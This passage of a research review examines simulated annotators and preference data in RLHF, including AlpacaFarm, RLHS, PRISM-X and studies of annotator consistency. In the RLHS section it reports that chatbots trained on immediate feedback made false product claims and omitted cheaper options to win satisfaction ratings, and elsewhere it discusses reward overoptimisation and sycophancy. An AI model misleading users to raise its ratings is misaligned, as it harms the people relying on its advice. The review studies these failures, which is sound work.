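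No source examined here resolves the conflict. Coste and colleagues came closest, because they used AlpacaFarm's instructions and took its reward model, trained on human preferences, as their gold model. They found overoptimisation with both clean and noisy labels. The remedies they tested improved best-of-n results over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. This is consistent with noise worsening overoptimisation without being necessary for it. But their learned reward models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and their labels did not come from GPT-4, so they did not repeat the condition in which AlpacaFarm found no decline. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues also used clean and noisy labels but did not address AlpacaFarm's result.

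A direct test would use GPT-4's labels to train reward models of several sizes, then use each model to select from up to 60,000 responses. If the small reward models overoptimised and the 7-billion-parameter one did not, size would be the likely explanation. If all of them eventually overoptimised, AlpacaFarm had stopped too soon. Without this test, a flat or rising curve from a consistent simulated annotator is weak evidence that a method is safe to optimise for longer.

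### Judging advice before and after its consequences

Simulated annotators can also help test a mechanism that would be costly or unethical to study by letting people come to harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. They hypothesised that such ratings depend on a person's prediction of the outcome, which the adviser can influence. A chatbot trained on these ratings may therefore learn to make people optimistic instead of helping them choose well.

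In their main setting, a simulated customer shops for a product with one essential feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot has information about the features of three products, but the customer has to ask for it. The customer talks to the chatbots of two stores, decides what to buy, and says which store gave better service. In one condition, the customer gives this feedback immediately after the conversation. In another, the customer first learns whether the purchase has the essential feature. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, plays the customer and simulates the outcomes. The team collected 10,000 training pairs for each task.

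Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the feature scored −1. For any other purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the quality of purchases fell. Satisfaction with a PPO-trained Llama-2-7B chatbot reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71. When feedback came after the outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and the purchase score was 0.18. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The television's product information did not specify the resolution. The chatbot trained on later feedback recommended the cheapest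 television that did have 8K.

Later feedback still left the chatbot some incentive to mislead. It told a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks about a suitable $950 model but did not mention another at $770. The customer found out only whether the chosen dishwasher had the right racks, so the feedback did not penalise the omission. Satisfaction and purchase scores were closer together when simulated customers learned everything about all the options.

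Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people, each given one shopping task with an assigned requirement. Half used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained on later feedback.

| Result with people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
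| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The study confirmed that the benefit of later feedback carried over from simulated to real customers in the same kind of task. It also supported part of the explanation, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Training on immediate human ratings would therefore have done little to correct the misleading chatbot's behaviour.

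Liang and colleagues call the immediate condition RLHF, but a language model supplied its labels too, so no chatbot was trained on human feedback. The difference of 0.05 in the human ratings could easily be due to chance, so the study can't show that human feedback would have actively rewarded the false claims. Simulated customers may have been easier to impress than real ones. The assigned requirements made the outcomes easy to judge, which suits a test of this mechanism but leaves out purchases where people aren't sure what they want.

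The team compared its simulated customer directly with people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants each. The model chose the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions, such as buying a product or leaving the store, matched people's 95% of the time. The ten store matches are limited evidence, because a model with a true match rate of 74% would match all ten about one time in 20. The majority vote also hid how much the participants disagreed.

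### Biases that simulated annotators share with people, and biases of their own

Checking a simulated annotator against people can reveal where the two differ, but not errors they share. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. Crowdworkers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%. This similarity is useful in an experiment that needs to predict crowdworkers' choices, but less desirable if the developer wants accurate answers.

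Training on simulated labels made answers longer and often more popular, but Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether it also improved accuracy or knowledge. The longer answers can contain false claims. When asked about the origins of Berlin, the original model wrote only that the German people had made the city. After training, it gave a long history that included a Roman conquest and a city called "Berlinium", neither of which is real.

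Other biases were specific to the simulated annotators. They tended to choose whichever response came first, so the team randomised the order. They also favoured text from the model they were built on. Using the same training data for every method limits this bias's effect on comparisons between methods, but not on comparisons with ChatGPT itself. In simulation, ChatGPT beat the PPO model by almost 15 points, while people put PPO ahead by two. Nine of the 13 simulated annotators used ChatGPT or GPT-4, so a preference for their own style may have contributed to this mismatch, though the team did not test this.

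Forcing a choice can also hide useful information. ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither response was better because the answer depended on personal preference. The team treated this as a formatting problem and made words like "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output. This helps a study that needs a winner in every pair, but the refusal may have been the right answer for some pairs, and their labels now look the same as those from pairs with an obvious winner.

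Newer judges may have weaker biases than those of 2023, but higher accuracy alone would not make them more faithful simulators. The GPT-4 prompt already agreed with people about as well as another person did, and it failed to reproduce overoptimisation because it was too consistent. A better model could make the variation between judgements less realistic even as the average judgement became more accurate.

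### AI labels and human labels since 2025

Researchers now routinely train on labels from language models, especially when the aim is general helpfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a method for choosing which response pairs to label, and uses a large language model as the annotator. The model scores every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The paper cites scale and reproducibility as reasons for using a model, and says the aim is not to fully replace human preferences. This use is sensible because the experiment compares ways of selecting pairs under one labelling rule, though a different selection method might work better with human annotators.

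Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels train models as well as human labels do. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar results from the two, whereas AlpacaFarm found a five-point advantage for human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) provides a more recent comparison, but its automatic labels came from probes (small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity) rather than a prompted judge. The study used a dataset with 50,000 human labels and asked four people to compare the resulting models' answers.

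With DPO, the original human labels were clearly better. People preferred the answers of the model trained on them in 61% of comparisons for one base model and 65% for another, while the model trained on probe labels won about 21% each time. With IPO, a related training method, people preferred the model trained on probe labels. The better source of labels can therefore depend on the training method, and the paper suggests that DPO is particularly sensitive to label errors.

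The same study concludes that automatic and human evaluation agreed on the direction of all six comparisons, but the human evaluation covered only 250 pairs, or roughly 40 per comparison. In one comparison with a model trained on random labels, human votes were split evenly, with 28.1% each for wins and losses. A check of this size can detect when an automatic judge picks the wrong winner despite a large gap, but it can't show that the judge measures small improvements correctly.

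Some studies use language models even where they need a human standard. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* combines many AI labels with a few human ones. In one task, it simulates a biased AI annotator by flipping 40% of the labels at random, and uses a strong language model in place of human judgement. One of its two training methods also needs judgements of responses that the model writes during training, and these come from language models too. The experiments can show whether the method recovers a chosen standard from noisy labels, but they are less informative about whether it corrects a bias that both language models share. Random flips also don't resemble a consistent preference for long answers.

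Leading developers publish little about how they divide labelling between models and people, but they still pay for human judgement. Lambert describes vendor contracts for human data, and OpenAI asked the public for rankings on contested questions even though it had a model that could apply its own written policy. These examples don't show what share of a finished model's training labels came from people. They fit the evidence from AlpacaFarm and RLHS, where a language model could supply cheap and useful labels, but the developer needed people to check whether the trained model had improved.

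## Simulating diverse populations

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators stood in for crowdworkers in general. A developer whose users live in many countries, or who wants a model that adapts to each user, also needs to know how people's judgements differ. Researchers often study this with persona-conditioned simulators, which are language models prompted with a profile of a person or group before choosing between responses.

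### From a profile to a prediction

A profile can contain demographic facts, a person's own description of their values, or a record of earlier choices. The researcher turns it into a short text, such as "You are a 34-year-old nurse in Chile who likes brief, direct answers". The model then receives a prompt and two responses and predicts which one this person would prefer. Repeating this with hundreds of profiles produces a simulated population.

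The kind of information in a profile matters as well as the amount. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) reports that profiles based only on values and identity can match or outperform fuller ones, with much less demographic bias. Longer or more fluent model-written summaries did not make up for missing structured information from real people.

Besides simulating one person at a time, researchers can describe a whole population and ask the model for a batch of varied answers, or ask it to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each response. These methods produce different errors, all of which can go unnoticed when the total is accurate.

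Suppose 60% of a population choose response X over response Y 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose X only 15% of the time. Overall, the population chooses X 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60% of the time. A simulator that gives everyone the same 60% chance of choosing X matches this total, but its best prediction for any individual is X, which is right only 60% of the time. Someone who knew each person's group would predict X for the first group and Y for the second, and would be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 88% of the time.

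A simulator can also exaggerate the differences between groups. If it predicts that the first group always chooses X and the second never does, when the true rates are 90% and 15%, X still wins 60% overall and the simulator gets 88% of individual choices right. Neither figure reveals the error, so a researcher who needs to know how people differ has to check the simulated differences directly.

### PRISM-X: people and simulations of the same people

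PRISM is a dataset that links preferences to the people who hold them. In 2023, its 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave demographic details, described their values and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should behave. They then talked to language models and rated up to four responses to each opening prompt. The sample was diverse but leaned towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

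Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of these people, from 52 countries, to compare four models:

- a standard Llama model from Meta
- the same model trained with DPO on the pooled PRISM ratings
- a personalised version, which also learned a numerical code for each person from that person's ratings
- a Llama model that received a description of the person in its prompt

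Participants talked to all four models without knowing which was which. They did this for a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing, each time rating the conversations from 0 to 100 and ranking the models. Compared with the standard model, the personalised model scored 5.8 points higher, the model trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points higher, and the model with a description in its prompt 3.6 points lower.

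The team then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, statement about AI behaviour and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the other, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

The simulation did well for the population as a whole. Kirk and colleagues converted the rankings into one score per model using Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. The scores from simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

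These correlations are calculated from only four models and depend heavily on the large gap between the two fine-tuned models and the other two. If a simulator copied the human ratings above but swapped the scores of the top two models, the correlation would still be 0.96. GPT-4o put these two models in the wrong order when it ranked the real conversations. A researcher who used those rankings to test whether personalisation beats pooled training would have got the wrong answer, although the difference in human ratings was small (1.5 points).

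The simulator may not have needed much information about individual people to get the broad order of the models right. The two fine-tuned models' first responses each averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 262 for the model with a description in its prompt. Ranking the models by length alone would give the human order, except that the two fine-tuned models would tie for first. People and simulated users favoured longer responses to a similar degree.

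### Predictions about individuals

The simulator did much worse at predicting how each person ranked the four models. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total of six pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. The self-consistency baseline compares each person's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

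| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Approximate share of pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The 32% in the second row, where GPT-4o played each person through four conversations, is about what someone could achieve without any profiles by naming the personalised model as everyone's favourite. People chose that model's opening response 32% of the time, and their final rankings imply that about a third of them liked it best. GPT-4o had a clearer advantage over this simple rule when it read the person's real conversations.

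People's own consistency limits what a simulator can achieve, but 0.57 is a demanding standard. Participants rated and ranked the same conversations in one sitting, so they could remember their first answers when giving the second. They might have agreed with themselves less a week later. The standard is especially demanding for the version in which GPT-4o held its own conversations, because GPT-4o ranked different texts from those the person had read.

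Position bias also made the individual predictions worse. The team randomised the order of the models, so each position should have won about 25% of the time. When people chose, each position won 23% to 29% of the time. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it preferred the first model in 34% of trials and the last in 15%. After its own conversations, the figures were 45% and 7%. Randomising the order spreads this bias evenly across the models, so the bias has little effect on the totals but adds errors to the individual rankings.

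### Conversations that people would not have

The prompts in a preference dataset determine which preferences it can record, and the simulated users wrote different prompts from the real users. The simulated users often raised familiar policy debates about remote work, work–life balance or universal basic income. Only the real users raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK, and they also discussed events that happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages a model from starting conversations on politically sensitive subjects, even when it is playing someone who would.

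The simulated users' messages were also much more alike, particularly on emotional wellbeing, where people varied the most. A developer who tests a support chatbot only on simulated users may therefore miss many of the ways real people ask for help.

Simulated users also wrote in a different style from real users. GPT-5.4 scored messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Real users' messages, which were informal and often fragmentary, averaged 7.3 for naturalness, while simulated users' polished paragraphs averaged 2.3. For sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, real users averaged 1.2 and simulated users 3.4. Simulated users also tended to repeat details from their profiles word for word.

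These habits were also associated with differences in the models' replies. In human conversations, a one-point rise in the user's sycophancy score went with a rise of about 0.15 in the model's next score, but in simulated conversations it went with a fall of about 0.08. Simulated users could therefore make a model look as if it resists flattery when, with real people, the user and model reinforce each other's sycophancy. These are statistical associations between successive messages, so they don't prove that one message caused the change in the next.

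Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator, GPT-4o with a profile in its prompt, as a widely used but "relatively naive" design. Newer simulators that learn from records of real behaviour may do better. For simulators like theirs, they recommend randomising the order of responses, starting some conversations from current news, and calibrating the simulator's style against real messages. Better opening prompts may not be enough, though, because the results were about the same when GPT-4o was given each participant's real opening prompt as when it wrote its own.

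### Simulated people who are too alike

A simulated population can also make accurate predictions about products while representing a very narrow range of people. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* describes a test based on about 268,000 Amazon reviewers. The researchers represented each reviewer's tastes as a point in a mathematical space, then placed simulated shoppers in the same space according to their answers about a set of products. The simulated shoppers ranked products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85, but they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real population. Coverage here means roughly the share of real people with a simulated shopper nearby.

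Within each group, the simulated shoppers had nearly identical tastes. Their average similarity was 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means that their tastes point in exactly the same direction, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real shoppers. These simulated shoppers were based on real people's histories and were far more realistic than those based on invented profiles. Part of the gap could come from the measurement, because the real and simulated shoppers' tastes were converted to vectors in different ways. The result held for two openly available language models and four product categories, but it is about shopping, not judgements of AI responses.

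Asking a model to simulate a whole population can cause the opposite problem. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic tested both approaches in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026). They collected 29 studies in which companies and other organisations had asked 2,073 people in total to choose between designs, such as app screens or illustrations. They gave GPT-4.1 the same 78 choices.

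| Source of choices | Evenness of choices (0 to 1) | Tasks where choices differed significantly from people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.86 | n/a |
| GPT-4.1 playing the whole population | 0.93 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 playing one person at a time | 0.28 | 91% |

Evenness here is normalised entropy, which is 1 when every design is equally popular and 0 when everyone chooses the same one. When the model simulated a whole population at once, it spread its choices too evenly, so a clear favourite could look like a near tie. When it simulated people one at a time, nearly all of them chose the same design. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found even less variety among one-person simulations in a test of where people first click on a screen, with an evenness of just 0.02.

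The whole-population version picked people's favourite design in 53% of tasks. Removing the details from its profiles made almost no difference, and neither did reducing the randomness of its output. A newer model, GPT-5.2, picked the favourite in 65% of tasks, but it was not significantly better on any of the measures of preference. The studies averaged about 70 participants each, which may have been too few to detect some real differences between people and the simulation. An independent replication would be useful because the underlying data are private and Kuric and colleagues all have ties to UXtweak, a company that provides a platform for running such studies with people.

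### More detailed profiles

Adding more detail to each profile to restore the missing variety can make the simulated people more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that richer profiles reduced diversity in both the models' internal representations and their answers. The study also simulated pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly about politics, moral dilemmas or website design, and the simulations failed to preserve these disagreements.

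Models that follow their profiles closely can push groups too far apart, which was the other problem in the invented example. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared simulated people whose profiles gave them high or low levels of a trait. Models that reliably ranked the "high" group above the "low" group often did so by placing them at opposite ends of the scale. Qwen3-32B separated the groups by 13.7 standard deviations, although a gap of four already leaves almost no overlap between two normal distributions. Fine-tuning for role play reduced the exaggeration but also made the population less varied. A model that barely followed its profiles produced the least human-like population.

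### Predicting how a population divides

Researchers can avoid role play by asking a model directly for the percentage of people who would choose each answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices, economic decisions and other judgements, with participants from more than 130 countries. Their score compares a model's error with that of a guess that gives every answer the same share:

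S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of the even guess)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one with the same error as a 50–50 guess scores 0. If people split 80–20 and a model predicts 70–30, the model is off by 10 points and the 50–50 guess by 30, so the score is 67. If people split 55–45 and the model predicts 65–35, the model is still off by 10 points but the 50–50 guess is off by only 5, so the score is −100. The same error therefore lowers the score much more when people are closely divided.

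Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, the highest of the 45 models. It dates from early 2025, and scores rose with model size, so current models may well do better. Giving models more time to reason did not improve their scores.

The most useful finding for preference research comes from Hu and colleagues' comparison of 13 models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and satisfy users. On questions where people largely agreed, this training improved scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the trained models did worse than the originals. Training began to lower scores at an evenness of about 0.8, which for a question with two answers means a split of roughly 76–24. The harsh scale can magnify this effect, but it can't change which of two models does better on a particular question.

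A likely explanation is that early training penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people commonly write, so the model learns to represent many views. Preference training then rewards it for concentrating on the kind of answer that scores highest. This can make the model less accurate at representing how people disagree, even if it also makes it a better assistant.

Models also predicted the responses of specific groups less accurately than those of whole populations. For the five leading models, the average drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 5.0 for political affiliation or ideology and 9.9 for religious practice. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differed, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

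### Choices that involve trade-offs

Many preferences depend on trade-offs, such as whether a more accurate answer is worth a colder tone. Political scientists study trade-offs with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two options with several randomly assigned attributes. For example, participants might choose between two immigration applicants who differ in education, occupation and country of origin. Researchers can then estimate how much each attribute changes an applicant's chance of being chosen.

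*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha et al., 2026) repeated six published studies, covering 13 experimental setups, using five language models to simulate the participants. Each simulated participant had the demographics of a real one and saw the same options. In every setup, all five models chose options with each attribute about as often as people did.

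That test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose half of the applicants have a degree, and people choose applicants with a degree 55% of the time. A participant who flipped a coin would choose them 50% of the time. These figures are about 0.04 apart on the study's distance measure, and the pass mark was 0.3, so a simulator could pass without having any preferences about degrees.

The harder tests gave weaker results. The models usually got the direction of an effect right, such as whether a degree helps an applicant, but their estimates of its size were often off by more than five percentage points, which is the typical size of an effect in well-known studies of this kind. Their estimates of differences between subgroups were even less reliable, and changing the language model could change the conclusions.

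No model passed the test for individual choices in any setup where the researchers could run it. The pass mark of 0.7 was a conventional threshold, not a measure of how often people would repeat their own choices, so this failure is harder to interpret than the gap in PRISM-X. Hung and colleagues treat the agreement on overall results as an upper bound, because all six studies had already been published and the models may have seen the results in training. They also chose affordable models over the most advanced ones, so the study tests common research practice in 2026 rather than the best available simulators.

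### When a model estimates a group's opinion better than people do

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when researchers need only a group's average opinion, a language model can sometimes estimate it better than a few of the group's members can. A single person's answer is a poor estimate of that average, even if the person belongs to the group and answers honestly. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no will be off by either 40 or 60 percentage points.

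The main test used 120 online comments. At least 50 people from each target group had said whether they personally found each comment toxic. Without seeing those answers, separate participants and several language models estimated what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. The GPT models in the main comparison had smaller errors than individual human estimators when estimating the opinions of women, men and non-binary people. For women's opinions, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

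A model that matches the average answer of four people is an advantage for a project that can afford only one or two labels per item, but four people is a low standard. The expected squared error of an average of k yes-or-no answers is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share who would say yes. If p is 0.6 and k is 4, this gives 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points. With 50 answers, the typical error is about seven points. A model that matches four people is therefore useful for sorting comments into roughly "most would object" and "few would object", but not for telling whether 55% or 70% would.

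Amin and colleagues expect models to do best when at least one of three conditions holds: the group is broad or varied, the budget for human labels is small, or the available annotators come from outside the group. Outsiders can be unreliable. For instance, women made much larger errors than men when estimating men's reactions. People are likely to remain better than models at making estimates for small, specific and cohesive groups. In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, one model's errors grew as groups became more specific, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. Human estimators were also better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently.

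Longer reasoning made some models less accurate because they started applying their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating people's reactions. The evidence covers only toxicity and conversational safety, and the researchers warn against assuming that it applies to politics, culture or taste. They also accept that some decisions should involve the people affected, even when a model's estimate is more accurate.

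This is consistent with PRISM-X, where GPT-4o also did well on averages and poorly on individuals. For a single yes-or-no question, an accurate average gives the size of the minority, but it doesn't show who is in it or whether the same people are in the minority on other questions. Suppose a population splits 60–40 on each of ten questions, and a model follows the majority each time. If the same 40% are always in the minority, the model would fail them on all ten questions. With the same ten averages, the minority could instead change so that everyone is in the majority on six questions, and the model would fail each person on only four.

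### Which experiments need realistic diversity

Researchers can use a simulated population that is too uniform if they are comparing ways of training one model for everyone, measure success by average approval and expect large differences. The comparison between fine-tuned and standard models in PRISM-X met these conditions, and both versions of the simulation gave the correct result. Hung and colleagues also consider simulated participants useful for pilot studies, where researchers want a rough idea of the results before they pay for human answers.

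Researchers can also run a mechanism experiment without natural diversity by setting the differences themselves. To test whether a training method can discover two groups with opposing tastes, they could program one simulated group to choose X 90% of the time and the other to choose it 15% of the time. Real people may not fall into such groups, even if the method finds the simulated ones.

Personalisation is different, because its value depends on how much people differ. In the invented example, giving everyone response X matches 60% of choices, while giving each group its usual favourite matches 88%, a gain of 28 percentage points. A simulator that treats everyone alike would show no gain, while one that makes one group always choose X and the other never choose it would show a gain of 40 points. Both would still reproduce the correct 60% for X overall. A study of personalisation therefore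 has to test its conclusions on the people it is personalising for, as Kirk and colleagues did.

Fair aggregation also depends on preserving the differences between groups, because its purpose is to stop a majority from hiding a minority's objections. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, multiplied the levels of support in two groups and accepted statements that scored at least 0.723. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one support a statement. It scores 1.00 × 0.70, or 0.70, and fails. Overall support is 90%, so a simulator that gave both groups this average would score the statement at 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, and it would pass even though 30% of the smaller group do not support it.

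## What only a test of the data instrument can show

Real respondents can also produce misleading data. Someone may misread the instructions or pick a response without caring which is better, and the resulting label looks like any other. Proxies can't show how often this happens, so researchers have to test the data instrument on the kind of people whose views they want to record.

| Question | Study design |
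| --- | --- |
| Who takes part? | Compare respondents with the target population, and compare samples recruited in different ways |
| Do they understand the task? | Ask some of them to explain the question in their own words, and include a few pairs with an obvious answer |
| Do they hold a view? | Offer a random half a "no opinion" option and count how many take it |
| Do they repeat it? | Ask the same people the same question days or weeks later |
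| Do wording and format change it? | Randomly assign equivalent wordings, orders and answer scales |
| What does their choice express? | Ask for reasons, and vary one feature of the responses at a time to see whether the choice follows it |

The team that plans to question 2,000 people could test both the stability of answers and the effect of wording in one pilot. It would ask 300 people ten questions and repeat them two weeks later, with new but equivalent wording for a random half of the people. If people repeat 90% of their choices under the old wording and only 70% under the new one, the wording is affecting their answers. If both groups repeat only 70%, the answers were already unstable, and rewording the questions may not help.

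### Who takes part

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when researchers ask the wrong people. Its dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The team screened for lasting ties to each culture, such as language, family background and length of residence, and recruited across ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups.

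The researchers then compared each culture's full sample with substitutes for it. A single demographic group matched the full sample less closely than a random subset did. On a survey of basic values, groups within a culture differed from one another almost as much as the cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the paper's measure). Language models playing members of each culture also did worse than random subsets of real members. The models' answers were generally closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In nearly every culture, they were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants themselves believed.

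The full sample is only a reference point, because Yao and colleagues aimed to cover the variety within each community, not to match its exact proportions. None of these comparisons would reveal a bias shared by everyone who signs up for such studies, but a second sample recruited another way, such as by letters to random addresses, might.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), examines whether a different choice of raters changes the trained model. Sortition is a lottery with quotas that make the people selected resemble the population, and many citizens' assemblies are chosen this way. The researchers started with 1,394 raters from PRISM and drew 145 whose age, religion, ethnicity and four other traits roughly matched those of US adults. They trained one model with DPO on only this panel's preferences. They trained another on all the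 raters' preferences, weighting each person by their chance of selection. GPT-5.2 judged how well each model's answers followed the public's principles from Collective Constitutional AI. Against a model trained on unweighted data, the panel model won 62% of comparisons and the weighted model won 52%.

If representativeness caused these gains, the panel model and the weighted model should have performed similarly, because the paper proves that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Something else probably helped the panel model, such as luck in the single panel drawn or the small amount of data. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel model saw each of its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, while the models trained on all 57,750 pairs saw each one twice. Sana and colleagues also tried fewer steps for the smaller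 datasets, and the models ranked in the same order with slightly smaller gaps. Comparing several panels drawn by sortition with several groups of 145 raters drawn purely at random would separate the effect of representativeness from that of a small dataset.

The quotas also did not cover location. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so a 40-year-old British Protestant could fill a place meant to represent an American one. A language model did the judging, so the experiment does not show whether Americans would prefer the panel model's answers.

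### Answers without a view behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues base their concerns about preference data on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave only weakly related answers on several issues. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

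The paper places answers on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes contain no information about what a person values. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and under different wordings, and they fit the person's related views and behaviour. Constructed preferences are in between. People form them on the spot from whatever comes to mind, but they contain some information. If someone chooses response A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. The paper also has a separate category for measurement artefacts, which come from a faulty question or a careless reading.

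Its four diagnostics all look for consistency. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions that involve the same value. None of these checks can detect that annotators interpret the same question differently. If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every check, and their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences. To find such cases, researchers need to interview annotators about what they think the question means, or test whether items work differently in different groups.

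Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to PRISM and to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared pairs of similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with 20% overall unless the most consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs or the median leaves out people with no inconsistencies, so the pooled figure is safer to use.

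In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

They chose between the first two categories largely by the text's content. If a text gave no plausible reason to prefer anything, as with a greeting, they called the inconsistency a non-attitude. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows mostly from this definition.

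PRISM is also an imperfect test of whether people rate the same response consistently. Participants scored several responses to an opening prompt together, so the same greeting might earn 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three good ones. For a similar reason, Sana and colleagues compared PRISM scores only within a single turn of a conversation. A better test would show people the same set of responses both times.

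### Does filtering remove legitimate views?

The least consistent annotators in PluriHarms also tended to be the most permissive. Those with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the others did. The paper's abstract gives the 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but the analysis reports them as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are the same size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by half as much, or 6.6 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

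The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because some of the people removed may really hold permissive views. Suppose a score above 50 means "harmful". Under the 15-point standard, someone who scores two equivalent prompts 20 and 45 is inconsistent, although both scores mean "not harmful", while someone who scores them 46 and 54 passes, although their verdict changed. The scale also favours strict annotators. Someone who gives almost everything 100 looks consistent even if they haven't read the prompts, whereas scores near the middle of the scale have room to vary in both directions.

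Some of the consistency checks also depend on the researchers' views of harm. In one analysis of seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts, the researchers judged that in four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. They labelled annotators "strongly inconsistent" if they scored such a pair the other way round by more than 15 points, though some of these annotators may have disagreed with the researchers about harm. Even annotators who agreed about the order were labelled "marginally inconsistent" if their scores were 16 to 30 points apart.

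The inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of it. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits also explained little of it. Filtering for consistency is therefore less likely to exclude a particular demographic group, but it can still make permissive judgements rarer in the data.

Asking the removed annotators again would help show whether the filter discards real views. If their scores for a prompt keep changing but stay on the permissive side, they have a weak view that the filter should not discard. If the scores are scattered across the whole scale, removing them loses little. Researchers could also discard answers on certain topics rather than whole annotators, since someone with no view about a greeting may have a firm one about abortion. It would also be useful to compare the filter with removing the same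 number of annotators at random, because close votes can flip no matter who leaves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

### Wording and format

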